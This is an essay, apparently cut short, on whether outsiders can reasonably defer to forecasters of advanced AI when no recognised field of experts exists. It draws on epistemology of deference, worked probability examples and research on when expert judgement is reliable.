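# Deferring to Experts on Advanced AI When No Recognised Experts Exist

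## Why advanced AI has no recognised experts

People who forecast advanced AI try to estimate when machines will be able to do most human mental work, and how much will change once they can. The answers matter to anyone choosing a career, writing a law or deciding where to invest. On most technical questions, a non-specialist would ask an expert and then *defer*, letting the expert's judgement replace or shift their own because the expert is more reliable on the matter. But no profession trains people to predict when advanced AI will come, and no body certifies them. One could therefore argue that nobody can defer about advanced AI, because deferring requires recognised experts and the subject has none.

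Confident predictions of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The following month, Patel interviewed two well-known forecasters (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence (AI more competent than any human expert) in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the halfway point for full automation at 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, provided that it comes this century.

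### The basic terms

Some of that spread comes from people using different terms. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so a very capable machine that nobody used would not qualify. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability, and means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a stricter term from the surveys that the research group AI Impacts runs, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

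Forecasters also define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute counts as AGI a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Hassabis also requires original thought. He proposes giving an AI only the science known before 1901 and testing whether it can derive what Einstein published in 1905. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, jokes that a neighbouring company's AGI had already arrived the month before. Two people could therefore expect the same machines in the same years and still give different dates for AGI.

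A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, properly given as a spread of probabilities over years. The median expert on the Institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Quoting only "2050" leaves out most of this. A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Kokotajlo's credence that companies will fully automate AI research during 2027 is only slightly above one half, much less certain than "expects superintelligence next year" suggests.

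A forecasting question *resolves* when its answer becomes known and someone can score the forecasts. After enough questions have resolved, one can judge a forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. Questions about AGI are awkward to resolve. The Institute asked its panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so the panellists' own opinions will determine whether their forecasts were correct.

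Two groups of people come up throughout the debate. *Domain experts* have training or professional experience in the subject of a forecast. *Superforecasters* earned the name through high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions.

### Karnofsky's missing field

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that few people can claim both kinds of skill on this subject because no field is devoted to the question of when transformative AI might arrive, and no job or credential makes someone an expert on it. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had spent several years commissioning and writing reports on that question.

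Advanced AI has no recognised experts partly because the subject spans several disciplines. Comparing an AI model with a brain requires neuroscience, and comparing its abilities with those of animals requires ethology. Estimating the cost of training a much larger model means fitting curves to past training runs. Growth economists and economic historians can study whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, which Karnofsky defines as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Historians can assess how exaggerated earlier enthusiasm about AI was. Philosophers of probability can ask what someone should expect if they know only how long people have tried to build advanced AI, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded.

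Open Philanthropy had to find different outside reviewers for each of several reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed the one that estimates when it will be affordable to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks that people do. Karnofsky drew from it a probability of about 80% for transformative AI by 2100. Academics who work on uncertainty and probability reviewed the one that uses only the length and scale of the effort to develop AI so far, and its central estimate for the same date was 20%. Each group could find faults in the report it reviewed, but neither was especially qualified to say how to weigh the two estimates against each other, and the final answer depends mostly on that weighting. Karnofsky's own estimate was about two in three by 2100.

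Karnofsky also doubted that forecasting transformative AI is well suited to being an academic field. It seemed to him closer to FiveThirtyEight's election model, which estimates who will win, than to political science, which studies how governments and voters interact. He likewise thought it closer to trading on financial markets than to academic economics. A professor of politics may understand elections deeply and still be poor at predicting their results. Karnofsky allowed for exceptions, since climate science is an academic field that puts a lot of effort into prediction.

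The comparison with election modelling and trading explains why professors have not taken up the question, but it makes AI forecasts seem easier to check than they are. Election modellers find out every few years how well they did, and traders find out daily, so people without a relevant degree can earn a reputation by being right. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so forecasters without credentials cannot build a track record of predicting it. At best, they can have a record on smaller, related questions.

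Karnofsky would not rely on AI researchers alone to forecast advanced AI, because they did not seem to have thought very hard about the subject and because building a technology is a different activity from forecasting it. He compared relying on them to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change, since those companies know only part of what matters. People in AI may know a larger part than the comparison implies, because a handful of AI companies decide how much to spend on the next models and see the results first, while a solar firm has little control over the climate.

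### The candidates

*Candidate experts* are people whom others put forward as experts but whose expertise has not yet been established. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reaches much the same view as Karnofsky in its overview *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which finds "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

AI researchers in general understand the technology, and they include a smaller share of enthusiasts than the staff of the companies trying to build AGI. But forecasting is not their job. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Eminent researchers also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Narayanan leads a Princeton team that studies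 how to evaluate AI agents. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at one of the field's main conferences, Narayanan (2026) takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The leaders and staff of AI laboratories know the most about the next generation of systems. But they also use their claims about those systems to raise money, and people who expect little from AI seldom go to work there. Hassabis's forecasts show how hard it is to separate inside knowledge from these influences. For a long time he put AGI at least five to ten years away. Early in 2026 he moved to three to five years, and by October to two or three, according to 程. He may have seen evidence inside the company that justified each change, or he may have followed the mood of the industry, and outsiders have no direct way to find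 out. People can also have an interest in being sceptical. LeCun left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up, which stands to gain if language models are a dead end.

Superforecasters are the only group whose members qualified by being measurably accurate. But nobody knows how far accuracy about elections and wars over a year or so carries over to a new technology over decades, and most superforecasters know less about AI than the researchers do. It is also hard to tell whether forecasters who know more about AI are more accurate about it. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record that had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Some of that gap may be due to the year's news, which included ChatGPT. The rest could be greater accuracy gained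 from study, or it could be that people who choose to study AI already think it is a big deal.

Economists are the best placed to say what advanced AI would change, because they have theories of growth and long records of how earlier technologies spread. But they cannot use those records to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Economists who model automation must rely on someone else for the year in which machines become able to do the work, and the rest of the model cannot correct for an error in that year.

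That leaves specialists in AI forecasting, such as Kokotajlo. They are the only group that takes the whole question as its job, but there are few of them and many know one another. Karnofsky, who belonged to this community, agreed with the complaint that its discussions were too small, homogeneous and insular. METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey on how AI might speed up AI research. It surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people it called "AI forecasting domain experts", a label that would have meant little a few years earlier. People also move between the groups. Erdil, who now works at a laboratory, was earlier the lead author of an economic model of automation at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI.

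### What has changed since 2021

Karnofsky could not see what a natural institutional home for this work would look like. Several partial homes now exist, most of them outside universities. Epoch AI tracks how much computing power goes into training AI models and how their abilities grow. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. In 2026 it spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up research there (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, so it can repeat a question and see who has changed their mind.

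This is more than Karnofsky had, but still some way from a profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, calls the infrastructure for forecasting AGI immature and lists four things it lacks: resolved forecasts for checking calibration, tests that AI models do not quickly master or learn to game, a continuous view of what current models can do, and independent checks on the most influential forecasting models. Language models drafted most of the review under human direction and checking, and it does not claim to be systematic, so it is more useful for identifying the gaps than as evidence about them. METR's stay at Anthropic has since narrowed one gap a little. The lack of resolved forecasts will last as long as AGI remains in the future, however many people work on forecasting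 full time.

### Three things that "no experts" can mean

People who say there are no experts on advanced AI may mean any of three things, and each supports a different argument against deferring.

People who say that advanced AI has no experts may mean that nobody's estimates of when transformative AI will come are more reliable than those of a careful outsider who has read the same public material. If so, there is no one worth deferring to, and a better way of finding experts would not help. Karnofsky does not go this far. Some people can understand a subject better than others even if it has no departments or degrees.

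They may instead mean that reliable people exist but outsiders cannot identify them. The lack of an established field supports this claim much more directly, because outsiders usually find experts through credentials and professional bodies. Outsiders could wait to see whose forecasts come true, but that is slow. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it surpasses every human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is treated as exactly 50%, his forecast makes an explosion two and a half times as likely as Erdil's does, and Erdil's makes the absence of one 1.6 times as likely as Kokotajlo's does. Either outcome would therefore be a reason to lean towards one of them, but would not show which is the better forecaster.

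The claim that advanced AI has no recognised experts may also mean that the people with the best claim to expertise disagree. This is plainly true, but of the possible meanings it weakens the case for deferring the least. Erdil and Kokotajlo trace most of their dispute to one mechanism, which Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems find ways to get much more research out of a fixed stock of computing power, the resulting better systems find more ways, and the loop produces large gains before it fizzles out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that this will happen, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not. Someone who trusted both would not get a single probability from them, but would still have good reason to reject 1% or 99%.

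## What deferring to an expert means and requires

In its simplest form, deferring means taking over an expert's credence unchanged. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of someone who opens a weather app and finds, to their surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. Someone who knows nothing about hurricanes would do well simply to believe the 30%. *Full deference* makes this a rule. Given that the expert's credence in a claim A is x, one's own credence in A should also be x:

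P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

Here P stands for the credences of the person who defers, and the vertical bar means "given that". The person's earlier opinion of A does not appear on the right-hand side, so it does not affect their resulting credence in A.

### The limits of full deference

Some philosophers and statisticians use this rule to define an expert. Roussos cites Haim Gaifman, for whom an expert is anyone whose probability a person would adopt merely on learning it. Under this definition, it is trivially true that full deference requires experts, because deferring fully to someone makes them an expert. The definition also doesn't help us decide who deserves deference. The claim that deferring requires experts is therefore informative about advanced AI only if "experts" means people who are in fact more reliable, whether or not anyone defers to them.

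Full deference works well with a calibrated expert, because the probability they state is the right credence to have on hearing it. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but Roussos thinks it can be reasonable to treat them as if they were. We do not know whether their figures are too high or too low, so we should still expect to do better with them than with our own first guesses. This defence is weaker for advanced AI because, as Roussos notes, this kind of calibration applies to events that happen many times. Outsiders also have some idea of the direction in which particular forecasters might err. For example, the head of a company raising money to build AGI is more likely to predict a date that is too early than one that is too late.

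The rule also fails when two experts disagree. Nobody can hold both Erdil's credence of about 20% in an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo's of more than 50%. Deferring to each in turn does not help, because a person who did so would end up with the credence of whichever expert they heard last.

A subtler problem arises with experts who doubt themselves, as any sensible forecaster of AI must. Suppose someone is certain that Kokotajlo is the best guide to the subject and therefore adopts all of Kokotajlo's credences. Kokotajlo presumably isn't certain of being the best guide, so the follower would have to be both certain and uncertain of the same thing. *Deference done better* avoids this contradiction by defining deference through decisions. Deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, to rely on their opinions rather than one's own. A student choosing a career could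 defer to Erdil in this sense even if neither of them is sure that Erdil deserves it.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

An expert may be more reliable than the person deferring to them because they have more evidence or because they make better use of the same evidence. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first kind a *database expert* and the second an *analyst expert*. The two call for different rules. A database expert already knows everything the deferring person knows, so that person can simply adopt the expert's credence. An analyst expert may lack some of the person's evidence, so the person should adopt the credence the analyst would have after learning that evidence.

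The case for listening to the superforecasters who gave their view on AGI in 2022, for example, is that they weigh evidence well, which makes them analysts. But their forecast predates several years of AI progress that today's readers have seen. A reader who trusts their judgement should want to know what they would say today, rather than adopt the old figure.

Staff at AI laboratories are closer to database experts, since they see the results of training runs before anyone else. They are not necessarily good at working out what those results imply for the world economy in 2035. Ideally, a good analyst would look at the laboratories' private evidence and report a credence. METR's three months inside Anthropic came close to this for one part of the question, the speed of AI research. Outsiders usually hear only an insider's conclusion, so they cannot separate the evidence from the insider's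 way of weighing it.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a person's own reasons once an expert has spoken. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's view should replace those reasons. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a red traffic light. Drivers who accept the authority of the law stop because the light is red. They may also have a reason to keep going, such as being in a hurry, or another reason to stop, such as fear of a fine, but they don't base their decision on either.

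Raz's main argument for replacement concerns track records. Suppose that someone is wrong more often than an authority on some range of questions and has no other relevant information. If they made up their own mind first and then gave the authority's answer some extra weight, they would still sometimes go against it. They would make mistakes at the authority's rate when they followed it and at their own higher rate when they didn't. They would do as well as the authority only if they followed it every time.

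Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing whether a light will flash red or green. When green comes up 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that the rats' success does not depend on replacement. A person who kept all their own reasons, but gave the authority so much weight that it always won, would also be right 75% of the time. Someone who followed the authority except when they knew it to be wrong would do better still, but they would have to keep comparing what the authority tells them with what they already know. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient can find the prescription absurd only by weighing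 it against other knowledge, which replacement was supposed to rule out. Someone who has set aside all their other reasons also cannot choose between two authorities who contradict each other.

Lackey therefore treats experts as advisers, whose testimony is added to one's other evidence. Jurors already use experts this way. They hear one for the prosecution and one for the defence, and no judge tells them to adopt either opinion in full. *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (Ward, 2016) reaches a similar view from English law, and argues that only a weak form of authority is suitable wherever people must be able to publicly justify their reliance on experts. That would include a parliament writing rules for AI.

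On the adviser account, a person's other evidence can outweigh what the experts have published. *Deference for Bayesians* gives the example of social science studies that found no benefit from Covid lockdowns. Keeping people out of crowded pubs clearly makes it harder for them to infect each other, so a reader should start out very confident that lockdowns work and conclude that most of those studies are wrong. But a crank could reason the same way, and the argument is only as reliable as the background knowledge behind it. Few people know anything about transformative AI as firmly as they know that infections spread indoors.

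A complete novice who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue usually cannot assess the answer. Lackey argues that the novice may still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable, and that this can justify giving the answer overwhelming weight. Such evidence is scarce for AI forecasters. Lackey adds that people can often tell who explains a subject clearly and listens well, even when they cannot tell who is right. This is more useful to someone who wants to understand the debate than to someone who wants to know when advanced AI will arrive, since a forecaster can explain a timeline patiently and still be wrong by thirty years.

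The two accounts have different implications when an expert is reliable on only part of a question. Suppose a forecaster has been right for years about how fast computer chips improve, but is unproven on how societies take up new technology. A student asks this forecaster whether transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Assume that it can arrive only if enough computing power is affordable by then. The student thinks there is a 40% chance of that, and a 25% chance that AI will transform the world if it happens, so the student's overall credence is 10%. The forecaster gives 90% for the computing power and two in three for the transformation, or 60% overall.

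On the replacement account, the student should adopt the forecaster's 90% for computing power. The forecaster has no authority on the social question, so the student keeps their own 25% for that and reaches an overall estimate of 22.5%. On the adviser account, the forecaster's view about society also counts a little. If it moves the student from 25% to 35%, the overall estimate is 31.5%. Both estimates are well below the 60% the student would reach by treating the forecaster's expertise in chips as expertise in AI generally.

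Either way, the student has to split the question up before deferring on any of it. Roussos describes a version of deference that suits this approach, in which the expert's report directly fixes one credence, possibly a conditional one ("if computing power gets this cheap, then..."), and the person adjusts their other beliefs to fit. But the student must still decide which figures to accept from whom, and a chip forecaster may be the wrong person to help with that decision.

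### How much a doubtful adviser should count

*Partial deference* means moving towards an adviser's view without adopting it. How far to move depends on how reliable the adviser is, and in simple cases we can calculate how far.

Suppose the student, still at 10%, asks a different adviser for a yes or no on whether transformative AI will arrive within ten years. This adviser says "yes" 80% of the time when the answer is yes, and 20% of the time when it is no. Out of 1,000 such situations, transformative AI would arrive within ten years in 100, and the adviser would say "yes" in 80 of them. In the other 900, the adviser would wrongly say "yes" 180 times. So 80 of the 260 yeses would be correct, and the student should raise their estimate from 10% to about 31% after hearing one.

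Now suppose the student thinks it equally likely that the adviser is guessing at random, and so says "yes" half the time whatever the truth. Averaging the two possibilities, the student should expect a "yes" in 65% of the cases where the claim is true and 35% of those where it is false. That gives 65 correct yeses out of 380, or about 17%.

The student ends up below the midpoint between 10% and 31%, which is a little over 20%, because the "yes" is itself evidence about the adviser. Given the student's initial 10%, a reliable adviser would say "yes" only 26% of the time, while a guesser would say it 50% of the time. Hearing "yes" therefore raises the student's credence that the adviser is guessing, from 50% to about 66%. Making a surprising forecast reduces the forecaster's credibility somewhat. That is reasonable if the listener's first opinion was reasonable, but a student whose 10% was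 badly wrong would discount a good adviser for disagreeing with it.

Stronger doubts shrink the effect further. If the student were 90% sure that the adviser was guessing, a "yes" would still raise their estimate from 10% to about 11%. It would have no effect only if the student were certain that the adviser was guessing.

Doubts about an adviser's bias weaken their testimony more than doubts about their skill. If an adviser would say "yes" 95% of the time whether or not transformative AI was coming, perhaps because their company depends on people believing it, their "yes" should not change the student's view at all. Their "no" would be just as uninformative if it were equally rare in both cases, but it would be strong evidence if they said it only when the evidence against was too strong to ignore. A sceptical forecast from someone selling AI can therefore be more informative than an enthusiastic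 one.

### The argument that deferring is impossible

The case against deferring on advanced AI can now be put as an argument with three premises.

1. One may defer only to someone whom one has reason to think more reliable than oneself.
2. Such a reason can come only from the marks of a recognised profession, such as degrees, licences and posts.
3. Nobody bears those marks on the future of AI.

It follows that deferring on the future of AI is impossible, in the sense that nobody can do it with good reason, although anyone can copy a forecast without a good reason. Someone who thinks that deferring is possible therefore has to reject at least one of the premises.

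People often trust each other without checking, which challenges the premise about greater reliability. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses two philosophers who defend such trust. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept what others present as true, as long as they understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Richard Foley thinks it reasonable to let others influence us "even when we have no special information indicating that they are reliable". If Burge and Foley are right, a student could start by believing whichever AI forecaster they happened to hear.

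Goldman shows how easily other evidence overrides such default trust, without having to settle whether the trust is justified. Someone with their eyes closed in a parked car may well believe a voice that describes the colours of passing cars, until they look and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. When two advisers contradict each other, default trust supports both equally, so the listener needs evidence about their abilities and their opportunities to know in order to choose between them. Similarly, how far the student with the yes-or-no adviser should respond to a second, independent adviser who says "no" depends on what the student knows about the two advisers. If they are equally reliable, the two answers cancel and the student is back at 10%. If the second adviser is right only 60% of the time, the student should end up at about 23%.

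Goldman also suggests that default trust might begin in childhood. Young children mostly hear adults talk about things that both child and adult can see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and could learn from this that people usually know what they are talking about. That experience gives little support to trusting forecasts, because neither the speaker nor the listener can observe the future.

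A better objection is that the premise that an adviser must be more reliable than oneself is plausible for full deference but not for partial deference. The student should move a little even for an adviser who is right 60% of the time, provided that the adviser's answer adds something to what the student already knew. The student needs only some reason to think that the adviser is more likely to say "yes" when "yes" is true than when it is false.

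A person's own experience, and not only a profession, can supply a reason to defer. People trust weather apps because they have got wet after ignoring them, and few users could name the meteorologists' qualifications. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, describes coming to trust a colleague, Anna Salamon, in a similar way. They disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script, while Salamon wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. Yudkowsky spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Yudkowsky had the more impressive public record in the subject at the time, so credentials would have been a misleading guide to whom to trust. The experience gave Yudkowsky a reason to defer to Salamon in later disagreements of the same kind. This is only one case, and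 a disagreement about teaching can be settled within months, whereas one about transformative AI cannot.

Nobody has a degree in forecasting transformative AI, but many people have recognised expertise in parts of the question, and findings from a neighbouring field can sometimes help check an estimate. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, describes estimating how many years of healthy life a doctor saves over a career, which almost nobody else had studied. Lewis's low estimate agreed with a wider consensus that medicine has played only a minor part in making people healthier. Growth economists might similarly check the economic half of an AI forecast. That would still leave Karnofsky's problem of who is qualified to weigh the parts against each other.

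### The dispute over epistemic modesty

Even people who accept that deferring is possible disagree about how much to defer. Lewis defends a strong form of *epistemic modesty*, according to which one's credence should, in nearly all cases, follow the balance of opinion among people at least as well placed to judge, and one's own opinion should count for no more than any of theirs.

The argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam's credence that a tree is an oak is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%, because the onlooker has no reason to favour either judge. Adam and Beatrice know that they are equally reliable, so neither has more reason than the onlooker to favour their own credence. Adam can't favour his on the grounds that the shape of the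 leaves is good evidence for an oak, because he already took account of the leaves in reaching 80% and would be counting them twice.

Averaging helps more as the group grows. If people's guesses scatter randomly around the truth, the average of ten guesses has about a third the error of a typical single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. These figures assume the errors are independent, but a small circle of AI forecasters who read each other's work may make the same errors.

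Lewis draws from this the rule of thumb that people should find those who are plausibly expert on a question and believe them if they agree. If the experts disagree, people should not be confident in any answer. Someone who becomes a convinced Keynesian after studying macroeconomics for a few months has only added an amateur's opinion to a side that many professionals already support. Lewis still wants people to think for themselves, since otherwise nobody would discover anything. They can keep two credences, one for how the evidence looks to them and another for what they believe after taking everyone else's views into account.

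Yudkowsky thinks that this kind of modesty makes people ignore good evidence about themselves. By Yudkowsky's figures, about a third of the people who currently believe they are awake are dreaming, so someone who judged themselves only as a member of that group would have to put a 33% chance on being asleep. But someone who is awake has far better evidence than their membership of the group, even though a dreamer might claim to have it too. Similarly, someone who has practised forecasting and checked the results need not assume that they are no better at it than everyone else who thinks they are good at it.

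Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone follows the modest rule consistently. A friend who had proposed treating everyone's opinion as an equally good signal refused to apply this to the existence of God, in whom most people believe. One could reply that only well-informed opinion should count, as Lewis says, but then someone has to use their own judgement to decide who is well informed.

Lewis asks people who think they can beat the experts what makes them better. Showing that economists are ideologically biased is not enough, because amateurs may have the same bias and less knowledge. Lewis's impression is that even well-regarded contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky reports never having seen modest people outperform others because of their modesty. Neither offers a systematic record, so these remarks do not settle much. The two views are also closer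 than they may seem. *Living in an inadequate world*, part of Yudkowsky's case for sometimes trusting oneself over institutions, warns that a sloppy thinker can always find a way to dismiss physicists on the Higgs boson as part of a broken academic system.

The future of AI is a hard case for modesty because it is unclear whose opinion counts as informed. Lewis compares it to asking, in the early 1940s, whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. We now know the question was about physics, but someone asking at the time would have had to work that out.

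Lewis suggests some ways to choose between experts who disagree. One can find out whether explosives experts changed their minds after talking to the physicists, or whether the physicists changed theirs. One can also look at what third parties did after hearing from both, as the American and German governments had. Sometimes it helps to split the question and defer on each part separately. Astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but they were wrong about whether anyone could produce it, which was not a question about astronomy.

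For advanced AI these methods give only weak guidance. The earlier dates from Samotsvety, the forecasting team that had studied AI closely, could be a case of explosives experts accepting the physicists' view, but later news or self-selection could also explain them. It is also unclear which experts today correspond to which experts in the examples. Economists who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, may be making the explosives experts' mistake. Or AI researchers may be like the astronomers, right about the machines but wrong about a social question outside their field. Choosing between these possibilities requires a view on what will limit AI's effects. Lewis concedes that sorting experts in this way begins to look like judging the question itself.

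If nothing shows which camp has better access to the truth, Lewis's advice is a "counsel of despair". Where so many capable people have failed to agree, the outsider will probably not do better and should not be confident in any answer. They will still have a credence, but it will be spread out, with some weight on AGI in the next few years and some on AGI after 2060.

Yudkowsky thinks outsiders should spend most of their time on the question itself, and less on who is reliable, including whether they themselves are. Someone who had followed the argument between Erdil and Kokotajlo about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and found Erdil more convincing, could then lean towards Erdil's 20%. That is good advice for people with evidence that they judge such arguments well. Most people have never scored their own forecasts, so they have no answer when Lewis asks how they are better. They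 would do well to stay between Erdil's figure and Kokotajlo's, however persuasive they find either one.

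## Whether anyone can be expert in AI's future course

Staying between Erdil's forecast and Kokotajlo's makes sense only if they know something about the question that a careful outsider does not. Both have worked on it for years, but people can study a subject for years without getting better at predicting it. So whether to defer to them depends on what makes someone an expert, and on whether anyone can become an expert on the future of AI.

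### What an expert has to know

Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. On Goldman's definition, experts on a subject hold more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than the great majority of people. But where nearly everyone is badly mistaken, someone could meet that standard by avoiding a few popular errors, so Goldman adds that an expert must also hold a substantial body of truths, while admitting that the threshold is vague. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), gives the example of Democritus, who may have known more about matter than anyone else in ancient Greece but was not an expert on its composition. Similarly, the best AI forecaster alive could know too little about AI's future to be an expert on it.

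As Goldman defines them, experts can also use what they know to answer new questions correctly. Someone who had memorised every score any AI model has achieved would know many facts, but might have no idea what the next model will score.

The word "expert" also has a weaker sense. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows many of the answers to both. Someone can be an expert in the weak sense by knowing the evidence and the debate thoroughly, even if they are largely wrong on the primary questions.

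Many people are experts on AI timelines in the weak sense. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, know the published evidence, and each can explain why the other disagrees. Nobody can yet say who meets the stronger standard, which requires a substantial body of truths, because most of the primary questions are still open. Even if companies fully automate AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo thinks slightly more likely than not, one correct forecast would not be enough to meet that standard.

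Outsiders can still learn from weak expertise which arguments already have a good reply. But weak expertise can exist in subjects where nobody predicts anything accurately. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to what people do. They therefore count someone as an expert only if experience or training has made that person repeatedly perform better than others.

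### When experience teaches people to predict

For decades psychologists disagreed about how good experts are. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that they had been studying different kinds of experts. Researchers on decision-making mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly, while cognitive scientists mostly studied experts in stable subjects, such as physics, and found them impressive. In Shanteau's view, how competent an expert can become depends heavily on the task.

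Weather forecasters have a favourable task because they make the same kind of forecast every day and find out the next day whether it was right. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared human forecasts of temperature and rainfall with the output of statistical models. The forecasters were highly accurate and mostly agreed with each other. They beat the model then in operational use and did about as well as a simple regression. Their accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

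Clinical psychologists find it harder to learn from experience, because they may never hear what became of a patient and no two patients are quite alike. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinicians, with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would relapse. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In a later experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, and built a statistical model of how each clinician used the test results. On new cases the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians had some knowledge but applied it inconsistently.

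Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein cite Meehl's and Goldberg's results in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for present signs to indicate what will happen, and people must have been able to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care, for example, could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

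The psychologists Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling sure is no evidence of skill. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he knew how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as predictions of a single company's share price, where outcomes are "effectively unpredictable".

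Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* when people get prompt and accurate feedback, and *wicked* when the feedback is missing or teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his diagnoses kept coming true.

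AI forecasters face a milder version of this problem, since a confident forecast can attract the money that helps to fulfil it. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a precedent. This is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies came to use it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Someone who kept predicting that the trend would continue was right for decades, but could have learned little from that success about technologies whose makers have no such target.

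### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of expert forecasting in 2005. In it, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living made forecasts over almost 20 years. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was, for example whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election.

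Tetlock rejects the claim, often made by people citing the result, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts did struggle to beat both specialists from other fields and simple extrapolation from how often such events had happened before. Their accuracy also fell the further ahead they forecast. But most of the questions covered one to five years, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts for decades ahead.

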